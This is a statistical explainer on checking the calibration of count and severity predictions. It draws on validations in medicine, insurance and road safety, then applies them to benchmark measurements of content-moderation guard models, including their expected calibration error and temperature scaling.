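The approximation 1/√O is rough for such small numbers, but the Poisson distribution gives exact limits. Four observed incidents are compatible with a true average of 1.1 to 10.2 at the 95% level. If the classifier predicted eight, the O/E ratio is 0.5 with an interval of 0.14 to 1.28, so it may have predicted about seven times as many severe incidents as it should have, or slightly too few. If no incidents had been observed, any prediction up to 3.7 would have been compatible with the data.

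The slope estimate is even less informative. With s = 0.74 and four incidents, its standard error is 0.68, so the 95% interval extends about 1.3 either side of the estimate. An estimate of 1 could not rule out a true slope of zero, in which case the predictions do not help identify which accounts cause severe incidents.

The same limit applies to the highest severity threshold. When p is small, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the standard error of α_c is again about one divided by the square root of the number of events. If reviewers grade 1,000 messages and find four at level 4, the standard error at that threshold is about 0.5. Grading another 1,000 messages that the classifier correctly rates as harmless would barely change that error.

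### Incidents from the same accounts

When counts are overdispersed, each incident provides less information. If the variance is four times the mean, the 650 incidents in the account example are equivalent to only about 160 independent ones. If all four severe incidents came from one person, they provide little more information than a single incident.

If some accounts persistently have more incidents than predicted and others fewer, adding accounts reduces the standard error of α_c more than observing the same accounts for longer. Suppose this variation makes the counts in outcome A follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 1. The standard error is then 0.097 instead of 0.039. Observing the same accounts for twice as long would double the number of incidents but only reduce the standard error to 0.093, because most of the new incidents would come from the same few accounts. Observing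 twice as many accounts for the original period would reduce it to 0.069.

Graded messages have the same problem when several come from one account. A simple remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole accounts rather than individual messages.

### Published methods for choosing a sample size

Medical researchers used to rely on rules of thumb, such as at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Snell, Archer and colleagues (*External validation of clinical prediction models*, 2021) tested these rules by simulation and found them unreliable, especially for the slope. When the predicted log-odds had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the 95% interval for the slope was wider than 1 even with about 500 events. For a model that diagnoses deep-vein thrombosis, the interval was 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200. Reducing the width to 0.2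 required 531 events among 2,430 patients.

No single number of events works for every model. Pavlou and colleagues assumed that 10% of patients have the event and aimed for a standard error of 0.15 for the calibration slope. They needed 202 events when the C-statistic was 0.64, 86 when it was 0.72 and 51 when it was 0.80. A model that discriminates better has more widely spread predictions, so its slope can be estimated from fewer events.

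Riley and colleagues calculate a separate sample size for each performance measure and use the largest. For the covid-19 model, the O/E ratio needed 423 patients, the C-statistic 347 and the calibration slope 949. These calculations depend on guesses about how the model will perform. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a method that accounts for the uncertainty in these guesses. In another covid-19 example, the slope determined the sample size under both methods, with 1,181 patients required by the Bayesian method and 1,056 by the conventional one.

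Riley and colleagues review methods for yes-or-no outcomes, continuous outcomes and the time until an event, but none designed for counts or ordered levels. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* notes the lack of criteria for outcomes with several categories. As a workaround, it applies the yes-or-no method to pairs of categories and takes the largest result. That result depends on which category is used as the reference.

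For severity levels, it makes more sense to apply the yes-or-no method to each threshold that triggers an action. The threshold that the fewest messages reach will usually determine how many labelled cases are needed. If 1% of messages are at level 4 and the analyst wants 100 of them, reviewers would have to grade about 10,000 randomly chosen messages.

Expected severity is a numerical prediction, so the formulas for continuous outcomes are the closest match. *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* applies a version by Archer and colleagues:

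n = Var(y) · (1 − R²) / SE(α_c)²

n = 1 + ζ² · (1 − R²) / ( SE(ζ)² · R² )

R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions explain. With R² = 0.4 and a slope of 1, estimating the slope to within 0.15 takes 258 cases. If the grades have a standard deviation of one level, estimating average severity to within a tenth of a level takes 231. If 1% of messages are at level 4, a sample of 258 would include only two or three of them. The formulas also assume that errors have the same variance at every prediction. This is unlikely for severity grades, since messages with a predicted severity near 0 are nearly all at level 0.

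An analyst who only wants to test whether a model is calibrated can use Delong and Wüthrich's test, which covers Poisson counts and the rest of the exponential dispersion family. It fits corrected predictions on one part of the validation data and checks whether they make the outcomes in the other part much more probable than the original predictions do. The threshold for rejecting calibration is valid at any sample size, but splitting the data can make the test conservative. In their experiments, the test had good power to detect medium or large errors in medium or large samples. Like the calibration bands, it assumes the predictions are in the right order.

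For counts, the most practical method is probably Snell and colleagues' simulation procedure, which they say researchers can adapt to any type of outcome. The analyst starts with the distribution of predictions expected in the validation data and a trial number of accounts, then simulates counts with a realistic amount of clustering, runs the recalibration regression and records the widths of the confidence intervals. After several hundred repetitions, the analyst adjusts the number of accounts and repeats the process until the average widths are acceptable. Snell and colleagues note that many samples will still have intervals wider than the average. A platform that can collect labels only once could instead require an acceptable width in 95% of the simulations, which takes more accounts.

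## Validation against real counts and grades in medicine, insurance and road safety

Real data are a harder test than simulations, because nobody knows the true averages and the errors can take any form. Researchers in medicine, insurance and road safety have tested models against real outcomes recorded independently of the model. Several found large faults that measures of discrimination had not detected.

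### Grades of coronary artery disease

After their simulations, Edlinger and colleagues studied 4,888 patients who came to a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, with symptoms of coronary artery disease. Each patient belonged to one of five categories: no disease, a narrowing that doesn't obstruct the artery, or disease in one, two or three vessels. The researchers fitted six types of model, all using the same eleven predictors, such as age, symptoms and other illnesses.

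Three of the models assume proportional odds, but for different comparisons. The usual version applies the assumption to thresholds ("this category or worse"). The adjacent-category version compares each category with the next one up. The continuation-ratio version models whether disease goes beyond a category in patients who have reached it. The other three are a continuation-ratio model without the assumption, a multinomial model and a stereotype model.

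To correct for overfitting, the researchers refitted each model to 200 random resamples of the patients. They measured how much worse each refitted model did on the original patients than on its own resample, and subtracted the average difference. The table shows the corrected slopes.

| Model | No disease | Non-obstructive | One vessel | Two vessels | Three vessels | Model-specific slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
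| Multinomial | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Stereotype | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Continuation-ratio, no assumption | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65–0.98 |
| Proportional odds, thresholds | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Proportional odds, adjacent | 1.37 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Proportional odds, continuation-ratio | 1.47 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

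Only the calibration slopes would have helped anyone choose between these six models. Their discrimination was almost identical, with a version of the C-statistic for ordered outcomes at 0.693 or 0.694 for all six, and calibration-in-the-large lay between −0.04 and 0.06 for every model and category. In the last row, a patient whose predicted odds of three-vessel disease are ten times another's has actual odds only about four times as high.

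That error comes from the model's form, not from overfitting. Edlinger and colleagues tested the proportional odds assumption in the threshold version and found that it failed, mainly for age and high blood pressure. The slope was 0.61 before the correction for overfitting, which changed it by only 0.01, so more patients from the same hospital would have left it about the same. The multinomial model did overfit. It has 48 coefficients where the proportional odds models have 15, and its slope for one-vessel disease fell from 0.97 to 0.89 after the correction.

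A reader who chose a model by its model-specific slopes would have chosen the wrong one. The continuation-ratio model without the assumption has the lowest model-specific slope, 0.65, but its slopes for the five categories are all between 0.86 and 1.02. The version with the assumption has model-specific slopes of 0.98 but the worst predictions of the six models. On the original patients, its estimated calibration index was 0.194, compared with 0.005 for the version without the assumption.

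How much the fault matters depends on the decision. The worst model has a slope of 0.98 at the threshold between non-obstructive narrowing and one-vessel disease, so a doctor who only needed to know whether a patient was above that threshold could have used it safely. It would not have been safe to use for finding three-vessel disease.

This was an internal validation, because every resample came from the same hospital's patients. It can reveal overfitting and a badly chosen model, but not how the models would perform in another hospital.

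### Flare-ups of chronic lung disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a closer parallel to incidents per account, since a patient can have several flare-ups in a year. The Acute COPD Exacerbation Prediction Tool (ACCEPT) predicts how many flare-ups a patient will have and how severe they will be. Its developers trained it on 2,249 patients from three clinical trials that admitted only people with a recent flare-up. When they tested it on a broader group, it was well calibrated overall but predicted too many flare-ups for patients who had had none in the previous year. A misuse model trained only on accounts with past violations could easily predict too many incidents for accounts without them.

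Safari, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *ACCEPT 2·0*, corrected the tool by fitting a smooth curve from predicted to observed rates in 1,803 patients. They then tested the corrected tool again on 1,091 patients in the placebo arm of a separate trial, taking the predictors from the first year and counting flare-ups in the second.

These patients had an average of 1.02 moderate or severe flare-ups a year, and the average prediction differed from this by 0.13. Safari and colleagues call this difference calibration-in-the-large, which corresponds to using an identity link. If the difference is predicted minus observed, the average prediction was about 1.15 flare-ups a year. The O/E ratio is then 0.89, and α_c with a log link is −0.12.

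The researchers assessed the spread of the predictions using plots of ten groups and an index of the average gap between predicted and observed rates. The correction reduced this index by 0.042 (p = 0.034) in patients with no recent flare-up. A curve that uses only the prediction could help this subgroup because past flare-ups are one of the model's predictors, so patients without any tend to have low predictions. It could not have distinguished between two subgroups with the same predictions, such as the two languages in the earlier example.

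The test also left out 433 patients, 28% of the total, whom the trial had followed for less than 0.3 years. Safari and colleagues found that these patients' predicted risks were similar to the others', but their actual rates may have differed, since people may leave a trial because their health is getting worse. A Poisson regression with exposure could have kept these patients and counted each one only for the time observed.

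In a larger test, *ACCEPT 3.0* (Lim, Mehareen and colleagues, 2026) applied the corrected model to 5,181 patients in 18 countries and found a much bigger error. The outcome was whether a patient had any moderate or severe flare-up within 12 months, so the test checked probabilities rather than counts. The C-statistic was a respectable 0.73, but the O/E ratio was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.60), and 0.51 for severe flare-ups.

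Lim and colleagues then gave each country its own intercept and all countries a common slope. This brought the O/E ratio to 0.99 and raised the C-statistic only slightly, to 0.75. The ratio of 0.99 is weak evidence that the correction will work elsewhere, because they fitted it to the same patients they tested it on. The earlier model's 0.57 is more informative, because that model was fitted without data from these patients.

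### Losses at small insurers

An insurer setting a price for a business customer has two sources of information, the customer's own claims history and a benchmark for similar customers. A small customer's history is mostly chance, so insurers give it less weight. The standard formula, known as Bühlmann–Straub credibility, is:

prediction = (1 − Z) · benchmark + Z · own history

Z = E / (E + K)

E is the customer's total exposure, and K is a constant that the insurer estimates from all its customers. The larger K is, the closer each prediction is to the benchmark.

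Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, tested this formula on public data from 96 US companies that insure commercial vehicles, treating each company as a customer. The outcome was each company's loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) relative to the market average. Morris fitted the formula to earlier years and tested it on 2006 and 2007. The calibration slope was 4.0 (90% interval 2.5 to 4.9) for the smallest third of the companies and 1.03 for the largest third.

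This slope comes from a least-squares regression of actual on predicted loss ratios, with more weight on companies with more exposure, so it uses an identity link and compares differences between loss ratios. If the formula predicted loss ratios of 1.00 and 1.05 for two small companies, their actual loss ratios would differ by about 0.20 on average. The predictions were far too close together, whereas overfitting usually spreads them too far apart. A log link would give a similar slope if all the predictions were close to the average outcome, but not in general.

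The slope also indicates how large the weight, Z, should have been. The formula moves a prediction away from the benchmark by Z times the difference between the company's history and the benchmark. If actual outcomes moved four times as far, the right weight was about 4Z. A typical small company had a Z of 0.16, which suggests the weight should have been about 0.64.

Morris's replacement estimates the weight from each company's characteristics and gives recent years more influence. Its fitted weights were between 0.61 and 0.67, and its slope for small companies was 0.99. The earlier formula went wrong by using a single K. Morris estimated K at 17,547 for all companies together but only 577 for the small ones, whose histories were much more informative than the formula assumed.

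The replacement reduced the weighted prediction error by 25%, with a 90% interval of 7% to 42%. A version of the standard formula with several manual corrections came within about 2.5% of the replacement, so much of the gain didn't require a new model. The evidence is also limited to 64 observations, from a third of 96 companies over two years, but even the lower end of the slope's interval, 2.5, is a serious error.

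A single slope for all 96 companies could have missed the problem, because the weighting gives the largest companies the most influence. Morris advises insurers to calculate the slope separately for each size band and to investigate if the interval excludes 1 in two or more consecutive cycles. The same check would suit a platform whose model pulls predictions for quiet accounts towards the platform average. Such a model could give a quiet account with a bad record a near-average prediction, and the busiest accounts would dominate any overall slope.

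### Crashes on North Carolina roads

The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a reference work for US road engineers, contains formulas that predict the number of crashes on a road from its traffic, length and design. Researchers developed most of them with data from a few states, so engineers elsewhere multiply the predictions by a calibration factor, the total number of crashes observed divided by the total predicted.

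This is the same as the O/E ratio, so with a log link its logarithm is α_c. The later calibration function is a · N^b, where N is the manual's prediction. This is the power law from the recalibration regression, with b as the slope ζ and ln a as the free intercept α.

Smith, Carter and Srinivasan (2017), in *Updated and Regional Calibration Factors for Highway Safety Manual Crash Prediction Models*, applied both methods to roads in North Carolina. The table shows the totals of their annual figures for 476 miles of rural two-lane road from 2010 to 2015.

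| Region | Predicted crashes | Observed crashes | O/E | α_c | Range of annual O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 481 | 858 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 1.66–1.93 |
| Mountain | 1,441 | 1,129 | 0.78 | −0.24 | 0.67–0.82 |
| Piedmont | 806 | 974 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 1.09–1.34 |
| All | 2,728 | 2,961 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.99–1.15 |

The manual's predictions were only 9% too low for the whole state, because overestimates in the mountains partly cancelled large underestimates on the coast. The regional differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the regions' annual ratios never overlapped in six years.

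Even small counts can reveal a large error. At 15 three-way junctions on rural multilane roads, the manual predicted 57 crashes over the six years and 20 occurred. The O/E ratio is 0.35, with an exact Poisson 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.54. But this estimate is too imprecise to be a good correction factor. Smith and colleagues report that the manual specifies a minimum of 100 observed crashes a year. A count of 100 determines the factor to within about 20%, by the earlier formula for the standard error.

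#### One factor or a power law

For the mountain roads, the calibration factor is 0.78. The calibration function that Smith and colleagues preferred works out at 0.85 · N^0.85, where N is the number of crashes predicted over six years. The slope is therefore 0.85 and the free intercept is −0.16. The two formulas give quite different corrections:

| Manual's prediction over six years | After the factor | After the function |
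|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

According to the function, the manual predicts too few crashes on roads where N is below about 0.33. The factor lowers those predictions further.

Smith and colleagues compared the formulas using cumulative residuals. They sorted the roads by corrected prediction and kept a running total of observed minus predicted crashes. This total fluctuates around zero if the predictions are right throughout the range. A steady rise means the predictions in that part of the range are too low, and a steady fall means they are too high. The running total was outside its expected limits for 71% of the roads with the single factor and 5% with the function.

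The function did not make predictions for individual roads more accurate. Its average absolute error was 0.72 crashes per road, compared with 0.71 for the factor. Recalibration corrects the average among roads with similar predictions, but much of the error on a single road comes from chance and from features the model leaves out.

A third formula kept crashes proportional to road length and applied a power of 0.68 to traffic and design features. Its average error was lower, at 0.66, but its running total was outside the limits for 89% of the roads. Smith and colleagues preferred the formula that applies a power to the whole prediction, though they accept that others might choose differently. Because the manual's prediction includes length, their preferred formula implies that doubling the length of a uniform road raises its crashes by only 80%, which is the exposure problem described earlier.

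The comparison probably overstates how well the functions perform, because Smith and colleagues fitted and judged all the formulas on the same roads. They also say that road safety researchers still disagree about whether to use calibration functions. But the National Academies, after reviewing comparisons of the manual's factor with its alternatives, also reported that the power function performed better than a single constant factor.

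### Exposure, recording and intervention

These checks were possible partly because the researchers could measure how much opportunity each case had to produce an outcome. For a road, the measures are length, traffic volume and years under observation. For an insurer, the measure is earned premium, and for a patient it is time spent in the trial. Platforms often have no agreed equivalent, and each way of measuring an account's activity gives a different incident rate.

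Recording also has to stay reasonably stable. All the North Carolina crashes came from the state's records, so differences in reporting rules are unlikely to explain the gap between the coast and the mountains. Comparisons between states are less reliable, and the *Highway Safety Manual* lists reporting thresholds and procedures among its reasons for calibrating. The COPD results have a similar weakness. Lim and colleagues note that the definition of a flare-up depends partly on subjective symptoms, so the number recorded varies with local medical practice. Their O/E ratio of 0.57 could mean that patients had fewer flare-ups than predicted, that doctors recorded fewer of them, or both.

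The researchers defined an event before they counted. Lim and colleagues, for example, counted two flare-ups within 14 days as one event. A platform needs a similar rule for a spammer who posts the same link 25 times. Moderation policies and reviewer instructions can change within months, and changing the counting rule halfway through the validation period would change the O/E ratio even if users behaved as before.

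The models in these studies had little or no influence on the outcomes used to test them. Morris used loss ratios from years before the new method existed. If an insurer had already used the method to set prices, its premiums and therefore its loss ratios would have changed, which is why Morris tells users to adjust past figures for price changes. Safari and colleagues expected a similar problem once doctors start prescribing based on ACCEPT, because the tool uses current medication as a predictor. They therefore also built versions without that predictor.

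Smith and colleagues dealt with intervention by leaving out junctions that had changed during the study period, for example through major construction. A platform that acts on its classifier's predictions also [changes the outcomes](#) it later counts, but it can't safely leave out the accounts it restricts or closes. Those accounts mostly have the highest predictions, so excluding them would remove the cases that matter most to the slope.

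## Benchmark measurements of moderation and misuse classifiers

Developers usually test guard models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of messages with reference labels. No published study appears to report a calibration slope or calibration-in-the-large for a safety classifier that predicts severity levels or incident counts. But researchers have measured the ECE of many yes-or-no guard models, and some have fitted corrections equivalent to estimating only the slope or only the intercept of the recalibration regression. Some newer guard models predict severity levels, and anyone with access to the level probabilities could check their calibration at each threshold.

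### Calibration error of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu and colleagues) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets of user prompts and chatbot responses. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, 11.4%. The highest average was about 28% for each task. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their predictions a confidence of 90% to 100%. The study left out commercial scoring services because their scores can't be read directly as probabilities.

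The averages depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only harmful requests. A model that called every message unsafe with complete certainty would have an ECE of 0 on both. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% and 6.3% on them, but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Without these two datasets, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1%, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest average instead, at 15.5%.

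Accurate classifiers weren't always well calibrated. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the model flags.) Calibration on responses also varied with the chatbot that wrote them. The guard model HarmBench-Mistral had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar.

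Part of the problem may be that guard models classify the prompt when they should classify the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank, which is harmless whatever the prompt, Llama-Guard3 gave it an average probability of being safe of 63% after safe prompts but only 16% after unsafe ones.

Newer guard models have lower calibration errors on some benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the models it compared. It also counts the messages that each model misclassified with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable.

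Yibo Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four guard models and six general-purpose language models on the same messages, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. The guards' average ECE ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks. On benchmarks without overlap, the guards averaged 13%.

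Calibration can also fail when the language model underneath a classifier changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier then ranked texts no better than chance and its ECE rose from 1.2% to as much as 22.6%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A recalibration regression would have given a slope close to 0, because the predictions no longer carried information about toxicity. Random noise is a crude substitute for a real update, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a real one may behave differently.

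### Why ECE does not determine the slope

ECE uses confidence in the chosen label, so it puts messages with harm probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the same 80% confidence bin. The slope and α_c depend on the difference between these two groups.

In this invented example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to 500 messages and 0.2 to another 500. Each row is a different possible outcome.

| Harmful among those at 0.8 | Harmful among those at 0.2 | ECE | O/E | α_c | Slope |
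|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.65 |
| 65% | 5% | 0 | 0.70 | −0.94 | 1.29 |

The first three rows have the same ECE, although the predictions are too extreme in the first, not extreme enough in the second and too high on average in the third. In the last row the ECE is 0, even though the predicted number of harmful messages is 500 and the actual number is 350. The classifier's "unsafe" verdicts are correct less often than predicted and its "safe" verdicts more often, and the two errors cancel within the bin.

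Hu also calculates ECE separately for harmful and harmless messages, which gives some idea of the direction of miscalibration. Llama-3.1-8B's error was 0.03 on harmful messages and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. The split doesn't test calibration, however, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have errors on both groups. If a classifier gives ten messages each a 0.7 probability of being harmful and seven are, its errors are 0.3 on the harmful messages and 0.7 on the harmless ones.

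### Corrections that fit half of the regression

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. For a safe-or-unsafe answer, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by T:

logit P(unsafe) = (1/T) · logit(p̂)

Temperature scaling is the recalibration regression with the intercept fixed at 0 and a slope of 1/T. Hu fitted T for the six general-purpose models on half of the messages and measured ECE on the other half, over 20 random splits. The table adds 1/T and the corrected value of a 99% prediction.

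| Model | T | 1/T | A prediction of 99% becomes | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.37 | 85% | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.18 | 69% | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.17 | 69% | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.16 | 68% | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.12 | 64% | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.11 | 62% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

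These are the closest published figures to a calibration slope for moderation, and they suggest that the predictions are far too extreme. But 1/T is not the calibration slope, because without an intercept, T also has to compensate for predictions that are too high or too low overall. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have log-odds of 3 and the other half −1, while the actual log-odds are 1 and −3. Every prediction is too high by 2, so the calibration slope is exactly 1 and the intercept is −2. Temperature scaling cannot subtract 2, so its best fit is a T of about 1.8, which would wrongly suggest that the predictions are too extreme.

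Llama-3.1-8B probably has this problem. It flagged 85% of harmless messages and missed only 8% of harmful ones, and after temperature scaling its ECE was still more than twice that of any other model.

In contextual calibration, the analyst asks the guard model to classify a blank message, treats the resulting probabilities as the model's built-in bias, and divides that bias out of every prediction. For two classes, this adds a constant to the log-odds, which changes the intercept and keeps the slope at 1. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction raises the log-odds of "unsafe" by 5.3 for every message. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this reduced WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts, which were all harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where many messages were not. Because the correction uses no reference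 labels, it can easily move the predicted total further from the observed one.

Temperatures may not transfer well between datasets. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on a single benchmark, XSTest, where Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Its average ECE on the other six prompt datasets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. *UniGuard* (2026) also tests Thermometer, a method that trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature for each output. The temperature can then vary, but the method still leaves out the intercept.

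Hu has published each model's probability and the reference label for every message, so anyone could fit the full regression and estimate the slope and α_c for yes-or-no moderation without running the models again.

The intercept would only apply to Hu's mix of messages, half of which are harmful. If only 1% were harmful and nothing else about the two kinds of message changed, the actual log-odds at every prediction would fall by 4.6. The free intercept would fall by the same amount, but the slope would not change. A benchmark slope may therefore be informative about live traffic even when the intercept is not, though live traffic also contains kinds of messages that the benchmark lacks.

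A classifier's error rates also depend on the wording of its prompt. Hu's prompt tells the model to answer A to flag a message and B to leave it. On a benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of harmless ones. After Hu swapped the letters, it missed 2% of harmful items and flagged 73% of harmless ones. Any calibration slope or intercept therefore applies only to the model with the prompt used to measure it.

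### Guard models with graded output

At least four guard models output more than a yes-or-no label: BingoGuard (Yin and colleagues), FlexGuard (Ding and colleagues), Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) and SafeAtlas Guard (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *SafeAtlas-VL*, 2026). SafeAtlas Guard is designed for conversations that include images.

| Model | Output | Source of the labels | Reported results | Level probabilities |
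|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | Levels 0 to 4 | Text generators for training, experts for testing | Detection of harmful content, overall and by level | From the scores of the level tokens |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Votes and disagreements among language models | F1, counting "controversial" as safe or as unsafe | From the scores of the label tokens |
| SafeAtlas Guard | Five levels and a score from 0 to 100 | Combined verdicts of three guard models on requests and responses | F1, accuracy, average error in levels, agreement with people | Direct output |
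| FlexGuard | Score from 0 to 100 | A language model's scores, adjusted to fit safe or unsafe labels | F1 at three thresholds | None, only a single score |

BingoGuard's levels come closest to severity in the ordinary sense. Yin and colleagues wrote rubrics for 11 topics, using criteria such as whether a response discusses a harmful act or gives instructions for it. To obtain training data, they trained a separate text generator for each severity level and labelled each response with its generator's intended level, which may differ from the response's actual severity. The 988 test responses are better for checking calibration because experts graded each one.

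Qwen3Guard's developers trained a strict and a loose model, and gave a message the middle label, "controversial", when the two disagreed. Such a message isn't necessarily half as harmful as an unsafe one, so an average of labels scored 0, 1 and 2 has no clear meaning. Threshold checks still make sense, because a strict policy flags both controversial and unsafe messages, while a loose one flags only unsafe messages. The best threshold depends on the benchmark. On the Aegis prompts, the largest model had an F1 of 91.4 under the strict policy and 76.0 under the loose one, while on OpenAI's dataset it had 68.8 and 81.3, respectively. A classifier with a good α_c on one of these benchmarks could therefore have a poor one on the other.

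SafeAtlas Guard's levels also measure disagreement among three guard models. Messages that all three classify as safe go to the bottom level, messages that all three classify as unsafe go to the top, and disputed ones go in between. A mild insult could therefore reach the top level if all three classified it as unsafe. SafeAtlas Guard directly gives the probability of exceeding each level. Its largest version chose the right level for 71.5% of test items and was within one level for 96.6%. These figures don't show whether its expected levels are too high or too low on average.

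The training method is likely to make SafeAtlas Guard's predictions too close together. Wang and colleagues spread each label's probability over neighbouring levels in a bell curve, so a message labelled 5 is not treated as certainly at level 5. If the curve had a standard deviation of one level, a model that learned these targets exactly would give messages labelled 1 to 5 expected levels of about 1.5, 2.1, 3.0, 3.9 and 4.5. With equal numbers at each level, regressing the labels on these predictions gives a slope of 1.3. SafeAtlas Guard also relies on the proportional odds assumption, so an analyst should check each threshold separately.

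Ding and colleagues rescaled FlexGuard's training scores to agree with older labels, putting safe examples between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. Two messages that both scored 50 would be rescaled to 20 and 70 if their original datasets had labelled the first safe and the second unsafe.

### From level tokens to expected severity

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the answer is a severity level, the formula for "safe" and "unsafe" extends to the raw scores of the five level tokens:

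p̂_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here is an invented example for one message:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of this level | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.456 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Probability of this level or worse | 1 | 0.938 | 0.770 | 0.314 | 0.037 |

The model would output "2", but its expected severity is 2.06. To check such predictions, the analyst repeats the calculation for every message in the validation set, then runs the four threshold regressions and the expected-severity regression.

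Some models output a severity level only after they output "unsafe". Their level scores are conditional on the message being unsafe, so the analyst has to multiply the average level by the probability of "unsafe" to get the expected severity. If that probability is 0.3 and the average level given "unsafe" is 1.75, the expected severity is about 0.53. Using 1.75 would make the model appear to overestimate severity by a factor of more than three.

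How informative a token's scores are also depends on its position. Qwen3Guard writes structured text such as "Safety: Safe", and the first token is uninformative because it is the same for every message. An analyst can instead supply the word "Safety:" and read the scores for the next token. Ding and colleagues set thresholds for Qwen3Guard using the scores of its answer tokens, although Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, argue that its structured output doesn't allow adjustable thresholds.

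FlexGuard writes out its reasoning before giving a score. By then the reasoning may have already determined the score, which would push the token probabilities close to 0 or 1. Running the model perhaps 20 times, with some randomness in the reasoning, and averaging the results would give a better estimate.

#### What a benchmark has to release

Accuracy and F1 figures are not enough to calculate a slope, and neither is a table of predicted and actual levels. For each message, a benchmark would have to publish:

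- the unrounded probability of every level, along with the exact model version and prompt
- the reference level, and each grader's separate grade if there were several
- an identifier for messages that share an author, a source or a grade, so that analysts can calculate honest standard errors
- the message's sampling weight, meaning how common such messages are in the traffic the benchmark is supposed to represent

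Sampling weights matter because benchmarks contain a far larger share of severe content than ordinary traffic. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, half the messages are benign and each of the four harmful tiers makes up an eighth. If 95% of a platform's messages were benign and 0.1% were in the top tier, each benign message would need a weight of 1.9 and each top-tier message a weight of 0.008. Without the weights, α_c would describe a platform where half of all messages are harmful.

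These benchmarks would not help assess the calibration of predicted incident counts, because they consist of separate messages and don't record how many incidents an account caused or how long it was active.

### Human and model graders

A calibration slope is only as good as its reference labels, many of which language models now assign. The next table compares the models' grades with other labels. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) had two language models score the severity of hazards that a household robot might cause.

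| Source | Grader | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Doubao-1.6-Pro, five tiers | People, 1,000 items | 69.9% for prompts, 63.2% for responses |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-5, five tiers | The same people and items | 51.8% for prompts, 52.8% for responses |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels from three guard models, five levels | People, 600 items | 52.5% exact, 83.8% within one level |
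| Farag and colleagues | Average of two language models, four levels | People, 30 pairs of hazards | Same order for 93.3% of pairs |
| Hu | GPT-5.5, flag or don't flag | Existing labels, 150 items | Kappa of 0.89 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Agreement was high on whether to flag a message, but the best grader in Ding and colleagues' test disagreed with people on the severity tier of roughly a third of the items.

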